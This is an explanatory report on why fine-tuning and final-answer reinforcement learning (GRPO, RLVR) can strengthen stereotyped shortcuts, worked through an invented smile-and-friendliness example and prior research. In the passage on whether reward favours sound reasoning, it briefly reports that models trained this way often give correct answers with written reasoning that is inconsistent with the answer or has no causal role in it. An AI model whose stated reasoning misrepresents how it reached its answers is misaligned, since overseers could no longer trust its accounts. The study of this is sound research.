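# Why fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from final answers can strengthen stereotyped shortcuts

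## Final-answer training, shortcuts and distribution shift

Shortcut learning is a common failure in machine learning. A model learns a rule that gives right answers on its training data but relies on something other than what makes those answers right. This matters for large language models, and for related models that also take images or video, because developers adapt them to particular tasks with further training, and much of that training scores only the final answer.

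The dataset in *IntentQA* (2026) contains questions about hidden intentions in video. Suppose a model is trained on one such question, whether one person in a short clip means to be friendly to another, and annotators have supplied the right answer for every training clip. The answer depends on what people say and do, their tone, and what happened just before. In most of the friendly clips, though, the person also smiles, and the model learns to answer "friendly" whenever somebody smiles. It does well on the training clips and on new clips from the same source, but it also answers "friendly" when a man smiles while mocking a colleague.

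The mocking words and the tone are causal evidence, meaning features of the input that determine the right answer. If the man offered sincere praise instead, the right answer would become "friendly". His smile is a cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. If he stopped smiling, he would still be mocking his colleague. A shortcut is a learned rule that bases the answer on a cue. It works on the training distribution (the population of clips that supplied the training data) but fails when the correlation changes.

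Whether a feature counts as a cue or as evidence depends on the question. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) discuss the remark "Nice job", which can be praise or sarcasm. They call a smile a generic cue because it may accompany either, and propose checking whether the speaker's tone fits the positive words. Elsewhere in the paper, smiling or laughing serves as good evidence because the question is only whether a clip's sentiment is positive or negative.

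The smiling case is invented, but research supports the worry behind it. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that spurious correlations alone could yield up to 99% accuracy on some theory-of-mind tasks, in which a model must work out what people believe or intend. Questions about belief were more prone to this than questions about intention, such as the one in the smiling case.

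### Training on answers

Most current models of this sort are end-to-end, meaning one network is trained as a whole to go from raw input to answer, with no separately checked intermediate stages. An older design might have used one program to transcribe the speech, another to classify the tone and a third to combine the two, and an engineer could have inspected each output. In an end-to-end model, nobody specifies what the intermediate stages should represent. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that the intermediate representations in standard networks don't have to be interpretable by humans, so they can include overly simple features that work only on one dataset.

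Many models now write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. This text is part of the model's output, and writing it does not by itself divide the network's computation into stages that are each checked.

In final-answer training, the only signal is the correct answer (a label) or whether the model's answer was correct (a reward). The training starts from a base model, which here means the model before the fine-tuning or reinforcement learning being discussed. Final-answer training has two main forms.

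Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given target outputs. Write $x$ for the input, here the clip and the question, $y$ for the target and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that target. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The loss is about 0.51 if the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, and about 0.05 if the probability is 0.95. Training uses the gradient to find the direction in which a small change to the parameters lowers the loss fastest, takes a step in that direction, and repeats. When the target is longer than one token (a word or piece of a word), the loss is the sum of the same term for each token, given the tokens before it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook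 on this stage of training, notes that pretraining uses the same loss function, but that here developers mask out the prompt so that the model learns to predict responses and not users' questions.

What a model learns from SFT depends heavily on what the target contains. In SFT on answers alone, the target for the mocking clip is only the word "unfriendly", and the loss contains no information about how to reach that answer. In SFT on worked solutions, the target also includes reasoning, perhaps a sentence observing that the man's tone contradicts his words, and the loss covers every token of it. Social tasks use both kinds of target. Ong and colleagues mention datasets with only sentiment and emotion labels, as well as one with reasoning traces written by people. This report's argument applies most directly to SFT on answers alone. Worked solutions can include information about the evidence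 that a label lacks, but they can also teach a model to rely on the cue if their writers relied on it themselves.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has no target text. The model samples its own outputs and an automatic check scores the final answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for a method that keeps the objective of earlier reinforcement learning from human feedback but puts a verification function in place of the reward model, a network that scores outputs by learned human preferences. The objective is the expected reward,

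$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x, y)\,\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training questions, $y$ is now an output sampled from the model, and $r$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For models that take images, *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) writes the same objective with a picture added to the question. The output contains reasoning and a prediction in a marked place, and the check compares only the prediction with the true answer.

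Developers have sometimes deliberately left the reasoning unscored. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, based the reward on the correctness of final predictions and placed no constraint on the reasoning process. Its researchers skipped the usual SFT stage because they suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. They also rewarded format, but that reward applied to the tags around the reasoning, not to its content. Process supervision, the alternative, scores the intermediate steps as well as the final answer.

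### How GRPO turns a score into an update

The objective does not yet say how to change the parameters. A widely used method for that is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model samples a group of outputs, 64 in that paper and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. A scorer gives each output a reward. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, the usual measure of spread:

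$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

The result, $A_i$, is the advantage of output $i$ in a group of $G$ outputs. Every token in that output gets the same advantage. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the model samples eight answers about the mocking clip and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every word of a correct output gets the same +1.73, including the final word "unfriendly" and all the reasoning before it, whether that reasoning was sound, irrelevant or mistaken. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, the standard deviation is zero, and Ong and colleagues, who also use GRPO, set the advantage to zero. Some papers,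 including *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), score answers +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, but the advantages are identical after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

The full method also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy. Lambert describes later variants, such as GSPO, CISPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, which differ in how they clip updates or average over tokens of long and short outputs. When the only reward is a score for the whole answer, these changes add no information about which part of the answer deserved that score.

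*DeepSeekMath* describes SFT and GRPO with the same formula, in which training moves the parameters along the gradient of each token's log-probability, multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT the coefficient is always 1 and the tokens come from a prepared dataset, while in GRPO the coefficient depends on the advantage and the model generates the tokens itself. RLVR can therefore reinforce only ways of reaching an answer that the model already uses at least some of the time.

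### Shortcuts, and stereotyped ones

Geirhos and colleagues gave the term "shortcut learning" its present sense. They define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world. Only some of the rules that fit the training data also work on new test data from the same distribution. These include the intended solution, which also works on data that differ systematically from the training set, and shortcuts, which fail on such data.

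A toy experiment in the same paper illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could solve this task, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or location. A small, fully connected network learned location. It easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing once the experimenters moved the shapes. Nothing in the training data marked shape as the intended solution. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule is "intended" depends on the observer, so it helps to speak of causal evidence. In the smiling case, one can ask which change to the clip would change the right answer.

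Using a cue is not always a mistake. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2026) observes that a model which learns a prior from its training data and combines it with what the video shows is doing what it was trained to do. The prior becomes a problem when the pattern behind it holds only in the training set, or when the model relies on it instead of the video.

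A stereotyped shortcut is a shortcut built on a stock association that the model already had before the training in question. The star-and-moon network had no prior association between stars and the top right corner, so its shortcut was not stereotyped. A shortcut based on smiles could be, because a pretrained model may already associate smiles with good traits. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) examined CLIP, a pretrained model that measures how well a picture matches a text. The study used artificial faces, varying the expression while keeping everything else fixed, and compared them with phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person". As a face went from a frown to a smile, CLIP matched it more strongly with positive descriptions and less strongly with negative ones. Expression shifted the scores more than age did.

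That result covers a single variant of CLIP, which does not write answers. Newer models that do write answers also judge people by appearance. *StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026) changed one visual attribute of a face at a time, such as hairstyle or clothing, and found shifts in the social judgments of six such models. Friendly versus unfriendly was one of the 25 pairs tested, though interpersonal judgments shifted less than judgments of wealth or style. All the faces kept a neutral expression, so the study did not test the effect of smiles. "Stereotyped" here refers to where the association came from. The association need not involve a social group or be false as a generalisation.

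### Distribution shift

Shortcuts cause harm under distribution shift, when later data differ from the training data. The relevant shifts here change the relationship between the cue and the right answer. Suppose half the training clips show friendly people, and 90% of the friendly people and 10% of the others smile. A rule that labels people "friendly" if they smile and "unfriendly" otherwise then scores 90% on new clips from the same source. If half the clips from another source also show friendly people, the rule's score there depends on how often each group smiles.

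| What changes | Example | Score of the smile rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | New clips from the same source | 90% |
| Cue removed | Every face is out of frame | 50% |
| Cue independent of the answer | Friendly and unfriendly people smile equally often | 50% |
| Cue reversed | 10% of friendly people smile and 90% of the others do | 10% |
| Topic only | Offices instead of kitchens, same link between smiles and friendliness | 90% |

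In the three middle rows, the right answer for a clip with given words and tone stays the same. Only the link between smile and answer has changed or disappeared, so a model that relies on words and tone should keep its accuracy. The last row is a different kind of shift, because it changes the topic. Unfamiliar vocabulary or settings can lower the accuracy of a model that uses the evidence properly, while a shortcut may still work. Whether accuracy drops or holds steady on a new topic is therefore only weak evidence of whether a model uses a shortcut.

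A reversed-cue test, which pairs the cue with the opposite answer from the one it went with in training, separates the intended rule from the shortcut most clearly. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) formalizes this test for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In training, instruction A always comes with visual cue A and instruction B with visual cue B, and the test swaps the cues. A robot that follows the cue then carries out the wrong task, so no test episode can count as both a success and a shortcut. If the cue is instead removed or made independent of the answer, a shortcut still gets some answers right by luck.

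A good experiment also needs a comparison model that had no chance to learn the cue. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) trained some image-quality rating models with a cue that tracked the correct rating, and others with the same cue assigned independently of the rating. It then tested both groups with the cue aligned and reversed. Another test is to remove the evidence and keep the cue. Shin and colleagues withhold the video and count how many questions a model still answers correctly from the text.

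### The argument in five premises

The claim that final-answer training can strengthen stereotyped shortcuts depends on the first four premises below. The fifth explains how such a shortcut leads to wrong answers.

1. When a route through the evidence and a route through the cue both lead to the right answer, final-answer training gives the two routes the same score.
2. In the training data, cue and evidence point to the same answer most of the time.
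3. Between routes that score alike, gradient training favours the one that is easier to learn, and this is often the cue.
4. Associations from earlier training tilt the choice further, towards cues that the base model already connects with the answer.
5. In later use the correlation between cue and answer changes, while the model goes on answering from the cue.

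## What a final-answer signal can and cannot distinguish

The first premise, that two routes to the right answer earn the same score, has a short proof. The proof assumes that the routes give the same answer on every training clip, but real cues rarely match the evidence that closely. If the routes disagree on even a few clips, the training signal distinguishes between them and can favour either one.

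### The equal-score argument

Two models can give the correct answer the same probability on every training clip even if one relies on the words and tone and the other on the smile. In SFT on answers alone, the loss on a clip depends only on that probability, so the two models have the same loss on every clip.

In RLVR the two models may write quite different reasoning. But the reward depends only on the final answer, so its expected value is simply the probability of ending on the right answer, averaged over the training questions:

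$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,P_\theta(\text{final answer is correct} \mid x)\,\big].$$

The formula no longer includes the reasoning, so the two models again get the same score. They also score the same on held-out data, the clips that developers keep out of training to check a model, as long as they give the same answers on those clips too.

In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) prove a version of this in terms of causal inference. They show that when reasoning from association and reasoning about causes produce the same output, neither the next-token loss nor an outcome reward distinguishes between them. They also define "reward entrenchment", in which a model is rewarded for a right answer it reached from a wrong causal picture and then relies more on that picture.

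A GRPO update shows when this can happen. Suppose a woman with folded arms smiles and warmly praises a colleague, and the model samples eight answers. Two outputs reason from the praise and tone, two reason from the smile, and all four correctly answer "friendly". The other four reason from her folded arms and answer "unfriendly". If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each correct output gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. The update therefore strengthens reasoning from the smile as much as reasoning from the tone. If all eight outputs had been correct, the model would not have changed, so an update can entrench the shortcut only if some answers in the group are wrong.

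Equal advantages can still strengthen one route more than another. If three of the four correct outputs had relied on the smile and one on tone, training would have reinforced the smile route three times and the tone route once.

### One example, three cases

To see what happens when the routes disagree, suppose half the training clips are labeled "friendly". Let $e$ be the probability that words and tone point to the same answer as the label, and $s$ the probability that the smile does (a smile points to "friendly", no smile to "unfriendly"). Assume these two events are independent given the label. Causal evidence determines the right answer, so $e$ falls below 1 only when something interferes, such as annotators mislabeling some clips or a poor soundtrack hiding the tone.

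| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence agrees with label ($e$) | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Smile agrees with label ($s$) | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Clips where they disagree and the evidence is right | 0% | 10% | 8% |
| Clips where they disagree and the smile is right | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Later accuracy if the smile becomes independent of the label: evidence / smile | 100% / 50% | 100% / 50% | 80% / 50% |
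| Later accuracy if the smile's link to the label reverses: evidence / smile | 100% / 0% | 100% / 10% | 80% / 10% |

The first two rows also give the training accuracy of a model that uses only the evidence or only the smile. The difference between those accuracies comes entirely from the clips where the two disagree:

$$e(1-s) - s(1-e) = e - s.$$

Clips on which both are right, or both wrong, cancel out.

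In **Case A**, friendly words always come with a smile and unfriendly words never do, so training doesn't constrain how a model answers when the words and the smile disagree. Four rules score 100% on this data: follow the words, follow the smile, answer "friendly" only if both are friendly, or answer "friendly" if either is. More clips from the same source or longer training can't separate these rules by score.

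**Case B.** The routes now give different answers on one clip in ten, and the evidence is right on all of these clips. In them, somebody mocks a colleague with a smile or offers sincere help with a straight face. The best possible model ignores the smile, because the words and tone already settle the answer. But the signal for learning this is weak, because moving from guesses to the smile rule raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, four fifths of the possible improvement. In SFT, a model that guesses has a loss of 0.69, and one that follows the smile with 90% confidence has a loss of 0.33. Once a model follows the smile, only the exceptions train it to use tone.

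*Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of setting, in which a model that ignored the cue could do as well as any other on the training distribution, but training in practice produces a model that uses a shortcut. For example, an image classifier may rely on the background even when the object in the foreground is always enough to give the right answer. Case B therefore leaves open why training favors the shortcut. One proposed explanation is simplicity bias, a tendency of networks to learn simple features first.

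**Case C.** Now the signal favours the cue. With balanced labels, each source of information adds to or subtracts from the log-odds of "friendly" (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "unfriendly"). The evidence contributes

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39,$$

and the smile contributes

$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = \ln 9 \approx 2.20.$$

When the smile and the evidence agree, their contributions add up to $\ln 36$, and the shared answer is right with probability 36/37, about 97%. When they conflict, the smile outweighs the evidence, and the smile's answer is right with probability 9/13, about 69%. The most accurate predictor on the training distribution therefore follows the smile in every conflict. It is as accurate as the smile rule, which is more accurate than the evidence alone in training but less accurate after either shift.

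In this example, the model with the lowest SFT loss answers from the smile but uses the words to adjust its confidence between 97% and 69%. Its loss is about 0.25, compared with 0.33 for a model that uses only the smile. In RLVR, by contrast, a model that uses only the smile already gets the highest possible expected reward, 0.9, because the words would change its confidence but not its answer.

So the claim that final-answer training gives "no signal" about how the model reaches its answer is accurate only in case A. It is too strong in case B, where the exceptions favour using the evidence, and it understates the problem in case C, where the signal pushes the model towards the cue.

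Colored MNIST, a standard experiment introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), has the structure of case C. A model sees a handwritten digit in red or green and must say whether it belongs to the group 0–4 or 5–9. The experimenters flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. They then chose colours that match the noisy label more often than the shape does in the training sets. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which reuses the set-up, reports that colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training set, 90% in the other and 10% in the test set. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the task to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour, as in the smile example.

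A rule based on colour alone would score 85% in training and 10% in the test, while a rule based on shape alone would score 75% on both. The model in the original experiment was trained in the ordinary way, to minimise average loss. It classified mainly by colour, so it did well in training and fell below chance in the test. Colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so the optimisation worked as it should.

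### When reward favours sound reasoning

There is also a positive result about GRPO. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that a reward for the final answer can favour correct reasoning even though nobody scores the reasoning. For a given question, let $\alpha$ be the probability that an output with correct reasoning reaches the right answer, $\beta$ the same probability for an output with incorrect reasoning, and $p$ the share of outputs with correct reasoning. In a large group, the average advantages are

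$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \quad \text{for correct reasoning}, \qquad \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \quad \text{for incorrect reasoning},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, training on average makes correct reasoning more common.

The theorem assumes that $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, on the ground that pretraining has given models strong logical priors. This assumption can fail in the smile example, where the evidence route corresponds to correct reasoning and the smile route to incorrect reasoning. In case A, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal on every clip, so the average advantage of both routes is zero. In case B, $\alpha$ is greater on 10% of clips and equal on the rest. In case C, $\alpha$ is greater on 8% of clips and smaller on 18%, and the reward favours the smile route across the training set.

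$\beta$ also depends on the form of the answer. Bad reasoning about a long calculation rarely produces the right number, so $\beta$ is small. On a question with two possible answers, random guessing gives a $\beta$ of 0.5, and a good cue can raise it to 0.9.

Experiments give mixed results on whether RLVR improves reasoning as well as answers. Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR, using another model to judge the reasoning. RLVR raised the chance of finding at least one output with both correct reasoning and a correct answer, whether they drew one sample or as many as 1,024. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) studied models that reason about images. RLVR raised their average accuracy on five benchmarks, but the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with the written reasoning did not rise. Correct answers with inconsistent reasoning became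 much more common.

A model's reasoning can be consistent with its answer without using the evidence, for example when it reasons from a smile. The written reasoning also doesn't necessarily affect the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested this by cutting the reasoning short and checking whether the model's answers changed. On some tasks the answers barely changed, even after RLVR.

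Sampling weakens the signal further in case B. Suppose the model follows the smile in 95% of its outputs and the evidence in 5%. On a clip where the smile misleads, a single evidence-based output among eight gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the seven others get about −0.38 each, which strongly reinforces following the evidence. But 66% of groups of eight contain no evidence-based output. Every answer in such a group is wrong, so the model learns nothing from the clip. With 16 outputs per group the figure is 44%, and with 64 it is about 4%.

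### Underspecification

Case A is an extreme example of a wider problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain. These models can behave very differently after a distribution shift, even though developers often treat them as interchangeable.

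In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe how they and their co-authors trained fifty image classifiers with the same design and data, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the examples. The classifiers performed almost identically on the standard test images, but on some sets of blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted images, their performance varied by orders of magnitude more. Models that detect eye disease also varied more on photographs from a new type of camera than the standard test would have suggested.

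The same group found that the random seed affected how much language models built on BERT, an early pretrained model, relied on correlations between gender and other attributes, such as occupation. In models that predict kidney injury from hospital records, the seed affected how much the models relied on physiological signals versus signals from how the hospital operates. Both cases resemble the choice between evidence and cue, in that ordinary accuracy did not determine how much a model relied on each signal.

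The choice of base model also matters. In the robot experiments of *When Listening Becomes Easier*, each of two tasks had its own camera viewpoint in training, so they are an instance of case A. When the experimenters swapped the viewpoints, a small model called SmolVLA never took the shortcut. Several variants kept SmolVLA's architecture but used a different pretrained vision-language model inside. The variant built on PaliGemma was the most prone to the shortcut. The variant built on the model that scored highest on general benchmarks also took the shortcut often, so general ability did not predict resistance.

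Underspecification explains why such models differ, but it does not by itself predict that most of them will rely on the cue. If only chance decided between rules with equal scores, some training runs would produce models that rely on the evidence. Explaining a consistent reliance on the cue also requires the argument's third and fourth premises, about ease of learning and earlier associations.

D'Amour and Heller also distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch between the training problem and how the model is used. Case C is such a mismatch. A developer who trained fifty models on it and kept the one with the best held-out accuracy would select for the shortcut.

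### Observation and intervention

Labelled clips are observations of what people did and which answer the annotators gave. Whether the smile determines the answer is a question about an intervention, namely whether the right answer would change if somebody removed the smile and left the words and tone alone.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that observations alone can't settle every question about the effects of interventions. For any causal model, there is another that produces the same observational data but different results under some intervention. In their invented example, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. These figures are correct, but they don't show the drug's effect on the whole population, of whom 25% would survive if everybody took it and 40% if nobody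 did. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest, and physicians mostly prescribe it to patients with a symptom that only resistant people develop.

In case A, the annotators may similarly have judged the clips by the words or by the smiles, and the data would be identical either way. An experimenter could edit the smile out of one friendly clip and ask the annotators again. Their answer would be evidence against one of the two explanations.

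Despite this theorem, Bareinboim and colleagues stress that researchers can often draw causal conclusions from observations by making assumptions about the causal structure. In case B, even a modest assumption helps a lot. If the annotators judged only from what the clips show, the mocking man with a smile serves as a natural experiment, and his label shows that the words count. Case C remains ambiguous. Its labels agree with the smile in 18 of every 26 conflicts, perhaps because the soundtrack hid the tone or because smiles swayed the annotators.

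Makar and colleagues show how to imitate an intervention by reweighting existing data. Their method needs an extra label for the cue on each training example. It gives more weight to rare combinations of cue and label, so that the two are independent in the weighted data. In cases B and C, each clip whose smile disagrees with its label would get a weight of 5, and each of the others a weight of about 0.56. The smile rule then scores 50% on the weighted data, while the evidence keeps its 100% or 80%, so the signal favours the evidence in both cases. The method cannot work in case A, because no weight can make up for combinations that never occur. Makar and colleagues exclude such cases by explicitly assuming overlap, which means that every combination that would occur if cue and label were independent must also occur in the training data.

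Bareinboim and colleagues list supervised learning as an example of observation and reinforcement learning as an example of intervention, but in RLVR the model intervenes only on its own answer. It can try "unfriendly" where it would normally say "friendly" and receive a different reward, but it can't remove the smile from a clip and find out what the right answer would then be. Sampling more answers to the same clips doesn't change the link between smiles and labels in those clips.

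Work on imitation learning reached a related conclusion before RLVR existed. In behavioural cloning, a robot or driving system learns by supervised training to predict an expert's actions from what it observes. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found that extra information can make such a system perform worse, because the information may include a correlate of the expert's actions that the system treats as their cause. By the same logic, a model that receives only the sound of a clip cannot learn the smile rule, and adding the picture could lower its accuracy after a shift. De Haan and colleagues' remedy is targeted intervention, in which the system either acts in its environment or queries the expert. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) suggests changing the objective so that the system learns what the expert would do if somebody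 put them in a given state, but leaves that idea to future research.

### Is it wrong to use a good predictor?

A Bayesian might object that a model reasons well when it answers from a reliable cue. People use base rates and facial expressions all the time, and ignoring a feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time would waste information.

The objection does not support the shortcut in case A. Four rules fit the data equally well there, so a Bayesian who began with equal confidence in them would still have equal confidence after training. For a smiling man who mocks a colleague, two of the rules give the answer "friendly" and two give "unfriendly", so the Bayesian should be undecided. But a trained network may well apply just one of the rules with confidence.

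In case B, a Bayesian who reads the evidence perfectly gains nothing from the smile. But a model that is still learning may misread the evidence. If it interprets words and tone correctly on only 80% of clips, and its mistakes are unrelated to the smile, then case B is equivalent to case C for that model. It does best by following the smile until it can read the evidence with more than 90% accuracy, and while it follows the smile, training does less to improve that reading.

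In case C, the objection holds for as long as the correlation lasts. Suppose a developer thinks the smile will keep its 90% agreement with the label with probability $q$, and will otherwise become independent of it. The smile rule then has an expected accuracy of $0.5 + 0.4q$, which exceeds the 80% accuracy of using the evidence only if $q$ is above 0.75. If the correlation would fully reverse instead of disappearing, $q$ must be above 0.875. A developer can't estimate $q$ from single-source training data and has to rely on knowledge of where the correlation comes from. A habit of one film crew or one group of annotators is less likely to last than a widespread fact about how people behave.

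Shin and colleagues also warn about models that ignore the video, which is a failing even when the correlation a model relies on lasts. A model can use a cue and still follow strong evidence against it, or at least lower its confidence when the two conflict. Their fine-tuned video model did poorly by this standard on differently written questions. On those questions, fine-tuning raised its accuracy without the video by 17 percentage points but did not raise its accuracy with the video.

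## Why gradient training often picks the cue over the evidence

In many experiments, nearly every training run ends up relying on the cue, though chance alone would leave some relying on the evidence. Gradient descent builds a rule in small steps, and whatever lowers the loss fastest at the start affects what later steps can learn. Researchers have worked out this process mostly on small networks and artificial data, where they can control how hard each feature is to learn.

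### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias at first seemed beneficial because it helped explain why networks with far more parameters than they need still do well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed its downside in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A "linear" feature, with one class on each side of zero, needs one piece, while a "slab" feature, on which the classes alternate in several bands, needs more.

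"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" proves a theorem about data with one linear feature, one three-band feature and many noise features. Either of the first two predicts the label perfectly. On the three-band feature, one class sits in the middle and the other at both ends. A network with one hidden layer soon makes almost no test errors, but its weights on the three-band feature barely move from their starting values. In the first updates, each hidden unit's weights change roughly in proportion to the average of label times input. Every example contributes to that average with the same sign on the linear feature, while the contributions from the two ends of the three-band feature nearly cancel. The linear feature then brings the loss close to zero before the network learns to treat both ends alike.

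Shah and colleagues found the same thing with images. They placed a handwritten digit above a photograph, always pairing zero with a car and one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. Randomising the photographs did not change their accuracy, but randomising the digits reduced it to chance, even though one of the networks could reach 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

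In those data the two features always agreed. In a further experiment, the simple feature was only 95% accurate, while several seven-band features were each 100% accurate. Small networks still scored about 95% on test data, and fell to 50% when the experimenters randomised the simple feature. When the experimenters removed that feature, the same networks learned the others and scored 100%. Varying the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) did not change the outcome. Because these earlier demonstrations had depended on hand-built features, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later rigorously defined the bias for networks with one hidden layer in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*.

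### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a related effect, in which frequent features leave little gradient for rare ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed this idea into a theory of training with cross-entropy loss, which is also the loss used in SFT.

The smile example shows how it works. On a question with two answers, each clip pushes on the model's output in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Take 100 clips whose words always match the label. A model that guesses has $p = 0.5$ on each, so the total push towards reading the words is 50. Suppose the smile also matches every label, and the model comes to follow it with 99% confidence. The push towards the words is then 1. If the smile matches only 90 of the labels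 and the model follows it with 90% confidence, the push is

$$90 \times 0.1 + 10 \times 0.9 = 18.$$

Half of that comes from the ten exceptions. The two groups push the model's reliance on the smile in opposite directions with a force of 9 each, so it stays roughly stable.

Pezeshki and colleagues prove a general version of this result for networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their parameters. When two features of unequal strength are coupled in the training data, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. They also trained a network on two classes of points separated by a curved boundary. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could also separate the classes, the network learned only the straight boundary. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

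On Colored MNIST, an ordinarily trained network had 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on a test with reversed colours. A network given the same digits in grey scored 73.0%. The researchers then tested their explanation by penalising large outputs, so that no feature could make the network very confident. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%. The network had still learned the colour, and when given only colour it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network. But its predictions from colour were less confident, so the digit's shape could override them. Because the settings were tuned on the test data, this comparison is better evidence for the mechanism than for the remedy.

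Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the point with a chess book that marks each best move with a red arrow. Once a network learns to read the arrows, training no longer pushes it to learn chess. They also note that gradient starvation can help when later data share the dominant feature, because ignoring weaker features then protects the network from overfitting.

### A preference for large margins

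In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that simplicity bias describes only the early part of training, so it does not explain why the network fails to return to the better feature later, when only the exceptions are left to fix. They built a task in which both features are linear. One coordinate of the input equals the label, $y = \pm 1$. Another is a cue that agrees with the label 90% of the time and is multiplied by 10. The remaining 298 coordinates are random noise.

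A linear model trained on 1,000 examples got all of them right, with a loss of around $10^{-9}$. On a test in which the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

An example's margin is the model's output multiplied by the label. When some linear rule fits all the training data, gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the rule with the smallest weights that still gives every example a margin of at least 1. Reaching that margin takes a weight of 1 on the perfect feature, but only 0.1 on the enlarged cue. The cue fails on about 100 examples, but each has its own pattern of noise, so the model can fit them with small weights on the noise coordinates. These weights raise the margins of the exceptions in proportion to the number of coordinates, but disturb the other examples only in proportion to its square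 root. Puli and colleagues prove that a rule combining the cue with memorised exceptions needs smaller weights than any rule that relies more on the perfect feature. The theorem requires that exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, that there are many noise coordinates per exception, and that the cue is large enough.

In the smiling case, a model could memorise the clips of smiling mockers by the wallpaper or a man's shirt instead of learning tone from them.

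Puli and colleagues tested the theory by training models with losses that favour equal margins on all examples. Relying on a cue that is right on some examples and wrong on others produces unequal margins, so these losses discourage relying on it. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is a cue for hair colour, accuracy on the worst-scoring group rose from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%. On CivilComments, where models judge whether online comments are toxic and mentions of demographic groups are the cue, it rose from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9%.

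The size of the effect depends heavily on training settings. In experiments by Pezeshki and colleagues, ordinary training scored only 40% on the worst CelebA group. Puli and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate and weight decay moved this score by more than 20 percentage points in their own experiments. They suggest that large values of both keep margins from growing.

### Whether the evidence is learned later

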